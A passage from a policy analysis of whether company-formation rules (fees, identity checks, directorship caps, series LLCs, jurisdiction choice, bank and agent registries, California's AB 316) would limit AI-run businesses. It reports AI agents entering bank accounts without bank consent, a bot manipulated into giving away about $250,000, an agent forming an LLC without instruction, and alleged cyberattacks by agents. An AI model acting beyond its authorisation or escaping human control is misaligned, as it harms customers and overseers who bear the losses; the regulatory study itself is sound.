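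The experiment measured offers rather than completed purchases, so some firms might have asked for a passport later. Both rounds also took place before Britain introduced its identity checks, which now apply whether a founder files directly or through an agent. British agents who verify clients must be supervised by an anti-money-laundering body.

Having to send ten emails to find a lax firm limits the number of AI-run companies less than it seems to. Sending them was never much of an obstacle, and it is none to an AI agent. A founder who wants 10,000 companies also needs only one lax firm, because it can sell the same customer as many as it likes. Companies House describes a case in which three connected firms helped overseas clients register British companies. Investigators found more than 11,000 companies that had been registered without proper checks, many with no real presence in the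 country. The High Court later wound up the three firms. Supervising a few thousand formation agents well may therefore limit foundings more than checking millions of directors.

### Faces and documents made by AI

A remote identity check usually compares a picture of an identity document with a live image of the applicant's face. Image and video generators have made convincing fakes of both much cheaper, so checks that rely only on appearance have become weaker. Checks that read the chip in a passport are much stronger, because the issuing government has cryptographically signed the data on it and an image generator can't reproduce that signature. Meeting the applicant in person, which the British system allows at a post office, also makes faking harder. Both methods exclude some honest people, such as those without a modern passport.

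Forgery would matter most if the law capped the number of companies one person could direct. Unlike real nominees, invented directors don't need to be paid and can't talk to the police. A founder who could invent 500 of them could still found 10,000 companies under a limit of 20 each, so a cap would only work if identity checks caught invented people. Even a perfect check would not stop founders from using real nominees, and the Northern Irish case suggests that nominees may be cheaper than forgeries anyway.

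### One filing, many compartments

In some American states, a founder can lawfully avoid most of the fees by using a series LLC, the structure that Okuno and Okuno proposed for AI. A series LLC is divided into compartments called series. Each series is normally liable only for its own debts if the owner keeps separate records and the certificate of formation gives notice of the arrangement.

In Delaware, an LLC can create an ordinary "protected" series by changing its operating agreement, which it doesn't have to file with the state. Forming 10,000 separate LLCs there costs $1.1 million, plus $3 million a year in tax. Forming one LLC with 10,000 protected series costs $110, plus $300 a year in tax, or three cents a year per series. AI agents could keep the 10,000 sets of accounts.

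Series have drawbacks. Courts in states without series laws may not respect the separation of liabilities between them, bankruptcy courts have little experience with them, and a bank may want more information before opening an account for one. Delaware also offers a "registered" series, which, unlike an ordinary series, appears on the public record and costs $75 a year. If every series had to register, the 10,000 series would cost $750,000 a year, and officials could at least count them. Under current rules, a limit on the number of LLCs would do little to limit the number of separate pools of money that software might be running, and a tougher limit would push more founders toward series.

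### The cost to honest founders

Nearly everyone who pays a founding fee is honest. At last year's founding rate, doubling the British fee costs founders about £41 million a year. The rise in the confirmation statement fee, from £34 to £50, is smaller but applies to all 5.5 million companies, so it costs them nearly £88 million a year if they all file online.

The identity check takes time rather than money. Companies House expected six to seven million people to verify their identity in the first year. At a quarter of an hour each, that is at least 1.5 million hours. In a February 2026 survey, 90 percent of those who had completed the check found it easy, and in a later survey 86 percent called it straightforward. If the other 14 percent were representative, about 900,000 of the people expected to verify would not call it straightforward. Overall satisfaction with Companies House fell from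 just over 80 percent to 75 percent, and the average wait on its phone line nearly tripled, to about four minutes. The annual report describes a customer on a remote Scottish island whose health made travel difficult and facial recognition unreliable, and who completed the check only after an adviser went over each step with them.

The government has estimated that having every identity on the register verified would give the register's users better information worth £210 million to £400 million a year. That benefit doesn't depend on there being fewer companies, so verification may well be worth its cost even if it hardly reduces the number founded.

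A cap on directorships would inconvenience far fewer people. By November 2026 Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments, so if its forecast of six to seven million people was about right, each person held about two on average. Someone who both owns and directs a single company can account for two. The people near a limit of 20 would mostly be professional directors, managers of large corporate groups and nominees, and a registrar could exempt the first two.

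Governments could also make the fee rise with the number of companies a person already has. If the first cost £100, the second £200, the third £300 and so on, a founder with one company would pay what they pay now, while one person registering 10,000 would owe about £5 billion. Spreading them over 500 nominees with 20 companies each would reduce the total to £10.5 million, plus whatever the nominees charge. That is still about ten times the total under a flat £100 fee. Among honest founders, the rising fee would most affect property investors, who often put each building in its own company.

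## Can founders escape the rules by choosing another jurisdiction?

A fee that rises with each new company affects only founders who use the register that charges it. A founder who would owe £10.5 million in Britain could instead form the same companies in Wyoming and still sell to customers in Leeds. The law makes this move easy. The number of founders who would make it is uncertain, and the best evidence comes from Scotland, where registrations of one kind of business fell by about 80 percent after a disclosure rule took effect in 2017.

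### How a company takes its law with it

Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts generally judge a company's internal governance by the law of the place that chartered it, wherever the company trades. Without this doctrine, a company trading in thirty states might have to follow thirty different sets of rules for choosing its managers. If a Nevada LLC's operating agreement leaves every decision to software, a California judge would normally ask whether Nevada law allows that. This is why Bayern thinks one permissive state would be enough for his technique.

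LoPucki objects that the doctrine covers more than its name suggests. The law of the chartering state also determines who may found a company, what founders must disclose, how much humans must take part and often whether creditors can collect from the owners, and these rules affect people who never agreed to them.

American states call a company "foreign" if it was formed in another state or country. A foreign company that does business in a state must register there, name a local agent to receive lawsuits, and pay roughly what a local company pays to incorporate. These requirements are the same for Delaware and Marshall Islands companies. States usually don't require registration from a company that only ships goods to local customers, so a founder with a thousand online shops may never have to register any of them where their customers live.

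A company can change its governing law after it is founded in several ways. It can sell everything it owns to a new company in the chosen place and then dissolve. It can also merge into a company there, or convert, which means it continues as the same legal entity under the new law. Delaware and Nevada also let companies from outside the United States exist under two laws at once and later drop either one. This would let a company that fears a ban at home prepare its exit years in advance.

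Inside the European Union, freedom of establishment gives a company formed in one member state the right to do all its business in another. In the *Centros* case of 1999, Denmark refused to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain and planned to operate only in Denmark, an arrangement that avoided Denmark's minimum capital rule. The EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register the branch anyway. Britain has since left the EU, but a founder can still choose the least demanding member state.

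Some European countries follow the "real seat" doctrine, which requires a company to incorporate where its central management is. If it doesn't, the country may treat the business as unincorporated, and the owners can lose their limited liability. EU companies can rely on *Centros* against this doctrine, and LoPucki thinks a 1954 treaty probably gives American companies much the same protection in Germany.

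California, Japan and India apply some of their own company law to foreign companies with strong local ties. LoPucki expects these laws to have little effect on an algorithmic entity, because rules about shareholder meetings and director elections don't matter to a company whose shareholders and directors, if any, follow the software's instructions. He is probably right about the current rules, but a host government could write new ones aimed at AI.

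### What governments earn from founders

Delaware's Division of Corporations brought in $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, or nearly $2,000 per resident, according to its *Annual Report Statistics*. The yearly franchise tax on companies supplies almost a third of the state's budget, WHYY reports in *Delaware Gov. Meyer touts incorporation growth, but hasn’t released tax revenue data*.

Wyoming earns much less. News Letter Journal reports that the state collected $50.5 million from 675,000 LLC filings in 2024 and $59.6 million from 830,000 in 2025, or about $100 per resident. An interviewee on Wyoming Public Media (2026) called the fees a "huge steady stream of revenue" that helps pay for schools, bridges and rural hospitals. The agents who represent these LLCs need to know little more than their basic contact details.

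Small island governments also compete for incorporations. The British Virgin Islands recorded 13,006 new incorporations by the middle of 2024, up 25.7 percent on the year before, according to its government's *2025 Budget Estimates*. The government's total revenue is about $411 million, a fifth of what Delaware earns from companies alone, so even a modest income from company fees would matter to its budget.

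Whether this money would stop a legislature from acting, as LoPucki expects, depends on the rule. In Delaware, a large corporation can owe up to $250,000 a year, while an LLC owes $300. The state's 1.65 million LLCs make up 72 percent of its entities, but if all of them paid, they would bring in about $496 million, or 27 percent of its taxes on companies. Ten thousand memberless LLCs would pay only $3 million, so Delaware could ban them with almost no loss of revenue, unless the ban worried the large corporations that pay most of the tax. If a rule requiring every LLC to name its owners drove away one in ten, the state would lose about $50 million a year, or 2.4 percent of what it earns from companies. Such a rule could hurt Wyoming more, because it depends more on small LLCs.

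### Romano's defense and LoPucki's reply

In 1993 Roberta Romano, then a law professor at Yale, called competition between states "the genius of American corporate law". She argued that to earn incorporation fees, states have to offer rules that investors value. If managers choose a state whose law lets them cheat shareholders, investors will pay less for the shares, so managers have a reason to choose a state with better law. Romano also credited competition with company statutes that respond quickly to changing markets. Participation in a company is also voluntary, so people who dislike its rules need not invest.

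LoPucki replies that if companies can choose their regulator and would rather have no regulation, competition among regulators produces "no meaningful regulation at all" rather than a race to the top or the bottom.

Romano and LoPucki are partly concerned with different people. Romano's defense is strongest for a listed corporation with thousands of shareholders, because they can sell their shares. An AI-run company with a single owner has no outside investors to protect, and an algorithmic entity has no investors at all. The people who might suffer are customers, unpaid creditors and anyone the company injures, and most of them have no say in where it is incorporated. Shareholders' ability to sell does little to protect them, so LoPucki has the better case on AI-controlled companies.

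His prediction that founders will choose the least restrictive place is less convincing. Wyoming charges $60 a year and requires little information, yet Delaware earns over thirty times as much. Founders evidently pay for other things, such as a specialized business court and law that investors already know.

Delaware does respond when companies threaten to leave, though. WHYY reports that Tesla, SpaceX and Dropbox have moved their incorporation elsewhere, and that in 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a law loosening the limits on deals involving founders and powerful executives. New incorporations in Delaware rose about 30 percent that year, while the national level was flat, according to *No DExit*, a page on Choose Delaware, the state's promotional website. The timing fits LoPucki's account, but the law may not explain the increase, because most new corporations are small and have little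 use for a law about deals inside very large ones.

### What happened in Scotland

A limited partnership has at least one general partner, who runs it and is liable for all its debts, and limited partners, who can lose only what they put in. A Scottish limited partnership is also a legal entity, unlike those in the rest of the United Kingdom.

The number of Scottish limited partnerships grew by 236 percent in the five years to March 2016, compared with 26 percent for limited partnerships elsewhere in the UK, according to *Limited Partnerships* (2018), a consultation by the British business department, BEIS. Private equity and pension funds had good uses for them, but these explained only part of the growth. By May 2017, more than 17,000 of the partnerships shared ten addresses. A scheme that moved at least $20.8 billion out of Russia had used 113 Scottish limited partnerships.

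Britain's ownership register, which lists people with significant control (PSC), covered companies from April 2016 but did not cover these partnerships until July 24, 2017 (Nicol, 2017, *Limited partnerships and the PSC register*). Founders registered 97 partnerships in October 2017, down from 487 in October 2016. Yearly registrations fell from 4,932 in the year to March 2017 to 751 in the year to March 2019 and 591 in 2020/21, according to a written answer to Parliament copied in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*.

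BVCA, which represents British private equity firms, attributes the fall to the disclosure rule and calls the rule workable for most legitimate businesses. BEIS also mentions two new kinds of limited partnership that Luxembourg introduced that summer, which may have attracted some investment funds. But the speed and size of the fall suggest that the disclosure rule was the main cause.

Some of the demand went elsewhere in the UK. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, counted new limited partnerships with anonymous owners before and after the rule took effect. The number fell by 79 percent in Scotland and rose by 142 percent in England and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. The second period was shorter, so the table also gives weekly rates.

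| | Jan 1 to Jul 21, 2017 | Jul 24 to Dec 1, 2017 | Weekly rate before | Weekly rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 2,014 | 422 | 70 | 23 |
| England | 238 | 577 | 8 | 31 |
| Northern Ireland | 138 | 168 | 5 | 9 |

Scotland lost about 47 registrations a week, while England and Northern Ireland together gained about 27. So a little over half of the lost registrations may have moved within the UK. The Herald is vague about when its later English and Northern Irish counts ended. If they ran to the end of December, the share would be closer to two-fifths.

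The government doubted that any had moved to Northern Ireland. It reasoned, in another written answer copied on Parallel Parliament, that a Northern Irish partnership is not a legal entity and so is a poor substitute for a Scottish one. But English partnerships aren't legal entities either, and their weekly registration rate nearly quadrupled. A better reason for doubt is that Northern Irish registrations had been growing for years, from one in 2013/14 to 73 in 2016/17. *Limited Partnerships* (2018), BEIS's December reply to the consultation of the same title, reports that no respondent could firmly explain the rise there.

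New limited partnerships also surged in Ireland, from 87 in 2015 to 466 in 2016 and 676 in 2017, before falling to 337 in 2018, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2024). The department links the surge to the Scottish rule and to Brexit. But most of the increase came in 2016, a year before the rule, so the rule can explain only the later part. Even if all the growth since 2015 had come from Scotland, it would amount to fewer than 600 partnerships a year, while Scotland lost more than 4,000.

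Some of the same kinds of customer seem to have been involved. The Irish Times' *New law to tighten rules on operation of Irish limited partnerships* (2023) describes promoters selling Irish partnerships in Russia and other former Soviet republics, and 848 partnerships sharing one Dublin office address. The Irish Times' *Pandora Papers* reports that two Irish partnerships seem to have first appeared in Uzbek investment deals in 2017, after the British reform. To close the gap, Ireland then planned a law that would require each partnership to keep an address in Ireland and would record the owners of partners from outside the European Economic Area. Britain tightened its rules for all limited partnerships in 2023.

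The Scottish case suggests that LoPucki is too pessimistic when he argues that rules against algorithmic entities could not work until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted them. The rules changed only in Scotland, and nearby jurisdictions offered obvious substitutes, yet perhaps half of the lost registrations did not reappear there. Some of the missing founders may have gone to places that nobody counted, or used ordinary companies with a nominee, so half is an upper limit on how many gave up. The Herald also found that some anonymous English partnerships were improperly listed as the controllers of Scottish ones, which let the owners keep using Scottish partnerships and remain hidden.

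AI could make moving easier. Five agents filed 56 percent of the Scottish registrations between January 2016 and May 2017, and when they switched to another product, their customers could easily follow. Software that compares the rules of fifty jurisdictions and fills in the forms would give any founder the same service. But an honest founder of AI-run companies has less reason to leave than a money launderer, unless the new rule is expensive to comply with.

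### Delaware while the federal disclosure law applied

The Corporate Transparency Act offers a weaker test. It applied in every American state, so founders could not avoid it by choosing Wyoming over Delaware. If disclosure deterred founders, American foundings should have fallen in 2024, when the federal government began collecting reports, and recovered after it exempted American companies in March 2025. The Delaware figures for 2022 come from the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations 2024 Annual Report*.

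| Year | New LLCs | New corporations | All new entities | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 231,196 | 58,662 | 313,650 | |
| 2023 | 218,708 | 59,729 | 298,165 | −4.9% |
| 2024 | 211,464 | 58,313 | 289,810 | −2.8% |
| 2025 | 235,393 | 74,716 | 334,461 | +15.4% |

These figures give no good reason to think that the law drove many founders away. The decline began a year before reporting did and slowed once reporting started. In 2025 new corporations increased by 28 percent and new LLCs by only 11 percent, although the LLC is the usual choice for someone who wants a small, anonymous company. The exemption may have contributed a little to these increases. The figures also can't show whether anyone who left went abroad.

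### Pressure on small jurisdictions

The Financial Action Task Force sets the main international standard for identifying who owns companies. Its members, which include the United States and the other leading financial powers, have agreed that authorities everywhere should be able to get adequate, accurate and timely information about the humans behind a company. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, but it cannot fine them. Banks treat customers from listed countries as riskier, which makes a company from one of those countries less useful to its owner.

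Small jurisdictions have often given in to international pressure. The task force's first blacklist, in June 2000, named 15 places, including the Cayman Islands and the Marshall Islands. Both passed new laws against money laundering, and the task force removed the Caymans in 2001 and the Marshall Islands in 2002. The EU put the Marshall Islands on its separate tax blacklist three times between 2017 and 2023, and removed it each time after reforms or promises of reform. So the pressure gets results, as tax havens' better performance in the Global Shell Games experiment also suggests, but those results may not last.

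The United States has resisted outside pressure far more successfully. In 2016 the task force rated American measures against the misuse of companies as inadequate, and the country has since passed a disclosure law but exempted its own companies from it. Banks can refuse customers from the Marshall Islands without losing much business, but they can't do that with customers from Delaware. A founder who wants a jurisdiction that can resist outside pressure would do better in Delaware or Wyoming than on a small island.

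Sanctions are a harsher tool, and incorporation can make software easier to sanction. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not block programs that nobody could own or change, because they were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the next year. A Marshall Islands company owns property and has a nationality, so it could not use that defense. American sanctions automatically cover any company at least half owned by a sanctioned one, but not a new company with a different nominee owner, so the Treasury would have to find each of those.

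### A Marshall Islands company with customers abroad

How well Hoel and Aguirre's scenario of machine corporations chartered in the Marshall Islands would work depends on what the companies sell.

Chartering a company abroad would give its founder hardly any more freedom to open a shop like Andon Market in San Francisco, and it would add paperwork. The company would have to register in California and, unlike a Delaware LLC, report its foreign owners to FinCEN. Its bank would still ask for a human, and California's employment and safety laws would still apply to the shop.

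A company that sells software and takes payment in cryptocurrency can escape the rules much more easily. It may not need to register in any American state, it has no premises to inspect, and it can do without a bank. The internal affairs doctrine does not cover injuries to outsiders, so a court could still order the company to pay damages for harm to a customer, but the money would be difficult to collect.

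A Marshall Islands company has no freedom of establishment in Europe. If its owner runs it from Berlin, a German court could apply the real seat doctrine, treat the company as unincorporated, and hold the owner liable for its debts. The doctrine is much harder to apply if nobody runs the company. Its "central management" might be a model in a rented data center that could be moved to another country overnight, and there would be no owner to hold liable.

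LoPucki points out that such a company could get European rights by moving its incorporation to a member state. It would then have to meet that state's requirements, including the EU's common rules on ownership registers. The EU can therefore limit this route by raising the minimum requirements for all member states. If the 1954 treaty works as LoPucki thinks, the EU has less control over a Delaware company, which would make Delaware the better base for this founder too.

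### What a host government can do alone

A government cannot decide who founds companies elsewhere, but it can set conditions on doing business within its borders. These conditions work best when the company needs something it can't move abroad, such as land, staff or access to a local bank. Britain's ownership register for foreign companies with property there relies on the fact that property can't be moved, though the register has large gaps.

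| Rule | Can a host government impose it alone? |
|---|---|
| Foreign companies with premises or staff must register and name their owners | Yes |
| Banks and payment firms must refuse companies with no identified human in control | Yes, for firms it regulates |
| Companies must pay for harm they cause locally | Yes, but collecting from assets abroad needs help from other courts |
| No person may control more than a set number of companies | Only for companies that register with it |
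| A company must close | No, only the place that chartered it can dissolve it |
| Officials can check who owns a foreign parent company | Not reliably without the other country's records |
| Investigators can trace payments across borders as they happen | No |

A rule that covers companies formed elsewhere often has to come from a national government. An American state that singled out companies from other states could face a challenge under the Constitution, which limits state interference with interstate commerce. Delaware's Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution requires states to follow the internal affairs doctrine, and LoPucki thinks the US Supreme Court has come close to agreeing. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, so it could require a human in control of every company that trades across state lines. EU members face a similar limit when they regulate each other's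 companies, and the EU could remove it with a common rule.

The rule for banks and payment firms would probably be the most useful of these to a host. It would cover online sellers that never register, regardless of which government chartered them. Companies that deal only in cryptocurrency could avoid it, but they would lose most ordinary customers.

A limit on how many companies one person may direct needs the most agreement among jurisdictions. Under a single national limit of 20, a founder who wants 10,000 companies must find 500 people to direct them. If each American state and the District of Columbia adopted the same limit but kept its own count, one person could direct 1,020 companies, and the founder would need only ten people. To prevent this, the states would have to identify people in the same way and share their counts, though their company laws could still differ. Delaware could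 not provide such a count today because its register doesn't record who manages an LLC.

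## Would fewer companies mean fewer AI-run businesses?

A nationwide limit of 20 companies per person, enforced by states sharing their counts, would slow the growth of AI-run business only if each business needed its own company. Many don't, because software can act through a person, an existing company, or a cryptocurrency wallet. A separate company matters most to a founder who wants to protect one venture's money from another's debts.

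### What an AI gains from a separate company

Meow, a San Francisco startup, has let AI agents open business bank accounts since April 2026. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) announced that agents could also form an LLC in any state in the same conversation as opening an account. He argues that an agent "needs a real business behind it" to make money, and suggests a separate LLC and account for each agent. He is selling this service, but he is right that software has no legal standing. The table compares the ways to work around this lack of standing.

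| | A company of its own | A person or existing company acts for it | Only a crypto wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The company owns it | The person or company owns it | The software controls tokens but cannot legally own them |
| Bank account | Yes, once a human passes the bank's checks | It uses theirs | No |
| Contracts and lawsuits | In the company's name | In their name | None, unless a court finds a human behind the wallet |
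| Separate debts | Yes | No, all the ventures share one pot | No legal protection, though creditors may find nobody to sue |

The only advantage that a cap on companies would really take away is keeping each business's debts separate. In an invented example, a founder has 100 ideas for small online ventures. Each needs $1,000 of capital, earns $400 a year and has a 1 percent chance a year of causing $50,000 of damage. If each venture has its own Delaware LLC, it pays $300 a year in tax and can lose only its own $1,000, so its expected loss is $10 a year. Each is worth running, and together the 100 make $9,000 a year after tax and expected losses.

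If the founder may have only one company, an accident in any venture can take the money of all the others. The chance of at least one accident among n ventures is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so each new venture increases both the money at risk and the chance of losing it, and the founder does best to stop at 24. But if each venture earned $1,000 a year, the founder would do best to run all 100 inside the one company. A cap on companies would therefore discourage ventures that are barely profitable and depend on leaving their victims unpaid, but would do little to stop more profitable ones.

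### Working without a new company

A company can run any number of ventures under different trade names, as Andon Labs seems to do with its gift shop. In Britain and the United States, a person can also trade in their own name without forming a company. That person is liable for all the business's debts, but an AI can do the same work as it would for a company.

Some agents already use people's bank accounts without the bank's agreement. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that large American banks found third-party agents operating in customers' accounts in October 2026, often because customers had handed over their passwords.

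A crypto wallet requires even less. Whoever holds its secret key can spend what is in it without giving the network a name. In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, White mocks a tool from the exchange Coinbase that gives any agent a wallet, jokingly instructing the agent to send White everything it has. According to BlockEden.xyz's *When AI Agents Own Assets* (2026), one platform, Virtuals Protocol, had reported more than 18,000 agents and 1.77 million paid jobs by the end of March 2026. No registrar had to approve these agents, though the figures are the industry's own and don't show how many agents were doing anything useful.

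A wallet is not enough for a landlord who wants a signed lease, or for a supplier who wants someone to sue over an unpaid bill.

### Three agents with money

The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey created in 2024. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Strangers then launched a joke cryptocurrency inspired by its posts and gave the bot large amounts of it. At its peak in 2025, the bot's wallet was worth at least $50 million. Ayrey approved every post, including the one that endorsed the currency, and a court would probably have treated him as the wallet's owner and the person responsible for it. In early 2025 he set up an organization that is meant to become a nonprofit and hold the bot's assets. The money had started to arrive months earlier, so a limit on founding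 would have delayed the nonprofit without preventing the bot from accumulating money.

In February 2026 an engineer known as Pash gave a bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers again created a currency and gave the bot a share. ForkLog reports that a user then asked for a few hundred dollars' worth of cryptocurrency to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the bot sent its entire holding of the new currency, worth about $250,000. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) attributes the amount to a bug that multiplied the intended gift by 1,000. Neither account mentions a company or a lawsuit. If the tokens had belonged to a customer, the obvious person to sue would have been Pash, who had supplied the money and the instructions. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) uses the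 incident to warn that users are responsible for their trading agents' mistakes.

The third agent did get a company. JBizNews reports that on May 1, 2026, the startup ClawBank announced that its agent Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio and obtained a tax number without direct instruction. It also had an insured bank account, according to Unchained. Accounts differ on how much a human did. Claw Times claims that nobody told Manfred what to do at any step, while Rentier Digital says that ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, filled in a form. A human's name was presumably on the tax application, which requires one. Aineko LLC is responsible for its own debts, and its owner, whom these reports do not identify, would normally not be personally liable for them.

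ClawBank later had two agents agree on a contract for a logo, after Conder told them to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. Conder's instruction supports Arvanaghi's view that agents need companies to make ordinary contracts. But the two agents that handled the most money did so without a company. These projects sought publicity and are not a representative sample, and a founder who wanted to hide would not appear among them.

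### Banks, payment firms and tax numbers

A bank checks its customers, whether they are new LLCs, Marshall Islands companies or people with no company. It also sees their payments afterward, so it may notice a thousand ventures sharing one account, which a rule on founding companies would not reveal.

Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) describes how an investor used an AI agent to open a bank account. The investor typed one prompt, and the agent did everything except approve the verification documents, which a human had to do. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had said in March that AI agents cannot open bank accounts because they fail identity checks. An agent still cannot pass these checks by itself, but one willing human can get it through in a few minutes. By default, Meow then has the human set daily caps and decide which kinds of payment the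 agent may make.

Banks have also begun to shift the risk to that human. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers in October and November 2026 that they are responsible for what third-party agents do with their accounts. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports the same change. At Citi, customers are responsible even if hackers take over the agent. The terms give account holders a reason to supervise their agents, however many companies they own, but an honest customer may have to bear the loss from a theft. The extra liability doesn't apply to Citi's own agents, so the terms also favor them over rivals' agents.

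Nominees and forgeries can defeat a bank's identity checks as well as a registrar's, and *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* warns of deepfakes in particular. The checks also don't apply when money moves directly between two private wallets, because no bank or exchange is involved. In a 2026 survey by the Financial Action Task Force, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated such transfers as high risk, according to 21 Analytics. The task force recommends avoiding decentralized finance services that cannot meet its standards.

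Officials can still exert some control over private wallets. Many people hold stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers keep their value close to a dollar, and FATF wants every issuer to be able to freeze coins when a court or regulator orders it. An agent paid in stablecoins therefore depends on a company that officials can find, while an agent paid in Bitcoin doesn't depend on one until it needs dollars.

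Tax numbers are a weaker check. Claw Times reports that Manfred received one within seconds, and the application does not test whether the individual it names controls anything. A person trading alone can often use their own number, and a company with a thousand ventures needs only one. However, since 2012 the Internal Revenue Service has issued no more than one number a day for each responsible individual. At that rate, one person would need nearly three years to get numbers for 1,000 companies, and 20 people would need 50 days. The limit slows mass founding and barely affects ordinary founders, but a founder can get around it, as with a cap on directorships, by recruiting more people.

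### Registering the agents

Governments concerned about what AI does could count agents instead of companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry of agents. It points out that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. In the proposed registry, each agent would be linked to at least one identified legal person, and software would check the agent's legal authority each time it acted. Revoking that authority would stop the agent from acting wherever others require registration.

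This would cover a thousand agents inside one company and agents working for people with no company. But a company is also a legal person, so an agent could be linked to one of Bayern's memberless LLCs, and the search for someone responsible would stop at the LLC. Hoel and Aguirre avoid this problem by requiring a human supervisor for each agent.

How much work registration takes depends on whether a human has to approve each agent. At one minute each, approving the 18,000 agents on Virtuals Protocol would take 300 hours, which is manageable. But an agent can copy itself in seconds, as in the home internet case that Arbel and colleagues imagine, and a person who had to approve every copy would soon stop reading the requests. Automatic registration would take much less work and would make agents easier to trace, but it would not limit how many there are.

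People who want to avoid the registry can run an unregistered model on their own hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists participants outside the scheme as a limitation, and claims that most organizations already contain AI agents that nobody approved. It proposes that organizations deal only with registered agents. This could work well for banks and large suppliers, which already have to check their customers, but much less well for two parties trading through anonymous wallets.

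### California's AB 316

A court can't make software pay damages, so liability rules have to specify which person or company pays. AB 316, now California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars an AI system's developers and users from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This applies whether the system operated through a company, a personal bank account or a wallet, so the law covers cases that a limit on founding companies would miss.

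The California Legislature acted even though California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with the defense. It described one who had tried, Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

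Technology and business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text addresses this concern by allowing defendants to dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

These exceptions limit the burden on honest businesses, but they also make the rule narrow. A victim still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim, and if an agent behaves in a truly surprising way, its user has a good argument that the harm was not foreseeable. The victim must also find a defendant with money. If an LLC used the AI, the victim may be able to sue only the LLC, because AB 316 does not remove the owner's limited liability. With 100 ventures in 100 LLCs, as in the example above, a victim with a $50,000 claim might win and collect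 only $1,000. A limit on founding companies would help because more money would be available to pay each claim.

Europe's new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026, go further by treating AI systems as products and making claims easier to prove. But Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that they exclude purely financial losses, such as money lost in a mistaken payment. The rules may therefore matter less for an online business, whose mistakes mostly cost people money. The same source notes that Britain has no liability rules specific to AI.

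The developer of the model is often the defendant with the most money. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, claiming that it had developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards. The case could help show how much care a developer owes the public, which AB 316 does not settle. The agents would not have needed a company for any of the alleged attacks.

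### How to tell whether founding is the limit

The most direct test would compare the number of AI-run businesses before and after a rule change, such as a cap on companies per person. Payment firms know how many online shops belong to each legal entity, and could estimate how many of those AI runs. Suppose a cap reduced the number of companies by 30 percent. If the number of AI-run shops also fell by about 30 percent, with no similar fall in places without the cap, then the number of companies probably limits the number of AI-run shops. If the number of shops stayed the same, the average company would have 43 percent more shops, and the cap would have changed only how founders organize their businesses.

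A quicker test is to look at what people pay for existing LLCs. When a permit is scarce, people pay far more for an existing one than the government charges for a new one, as they once did for New York taxi medallions. If founders of AI-run businesses could easily get a new LLC, they would pay little more for one formed in advance than the $110 filing fee plus a charge for the seller's work. A much higher price for an LLC that already had a verified bank account would suggest that opening the account was the obstacle.

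Platforms such as Meow could also publish the step at which applications stall. In Archetype's account, the agent stopped only at identity verification, and in Delaware a founder can pay to form an LLC within an hour. One investor's experience is very little evidence, but it is consistent with the British figures, which show software company registrations rising even as founding became more expensive. Founding is probably not the main limit today on AI-run businesses with human owners.

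An algorithmic entity is by definition a legal entity, so it cannot exist until someone or something founds it. A limit on founding companies would therefore directly limit the number of algorithmic entities, provided it also covered subsidiaries and series. But the agents most like them today, such as Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde, had no company when they received their money. If a ban on memberless LLCs led people to leave software running with only a crypto wallet, there would be fewer algorithmic entities but just as much software that no human controls.
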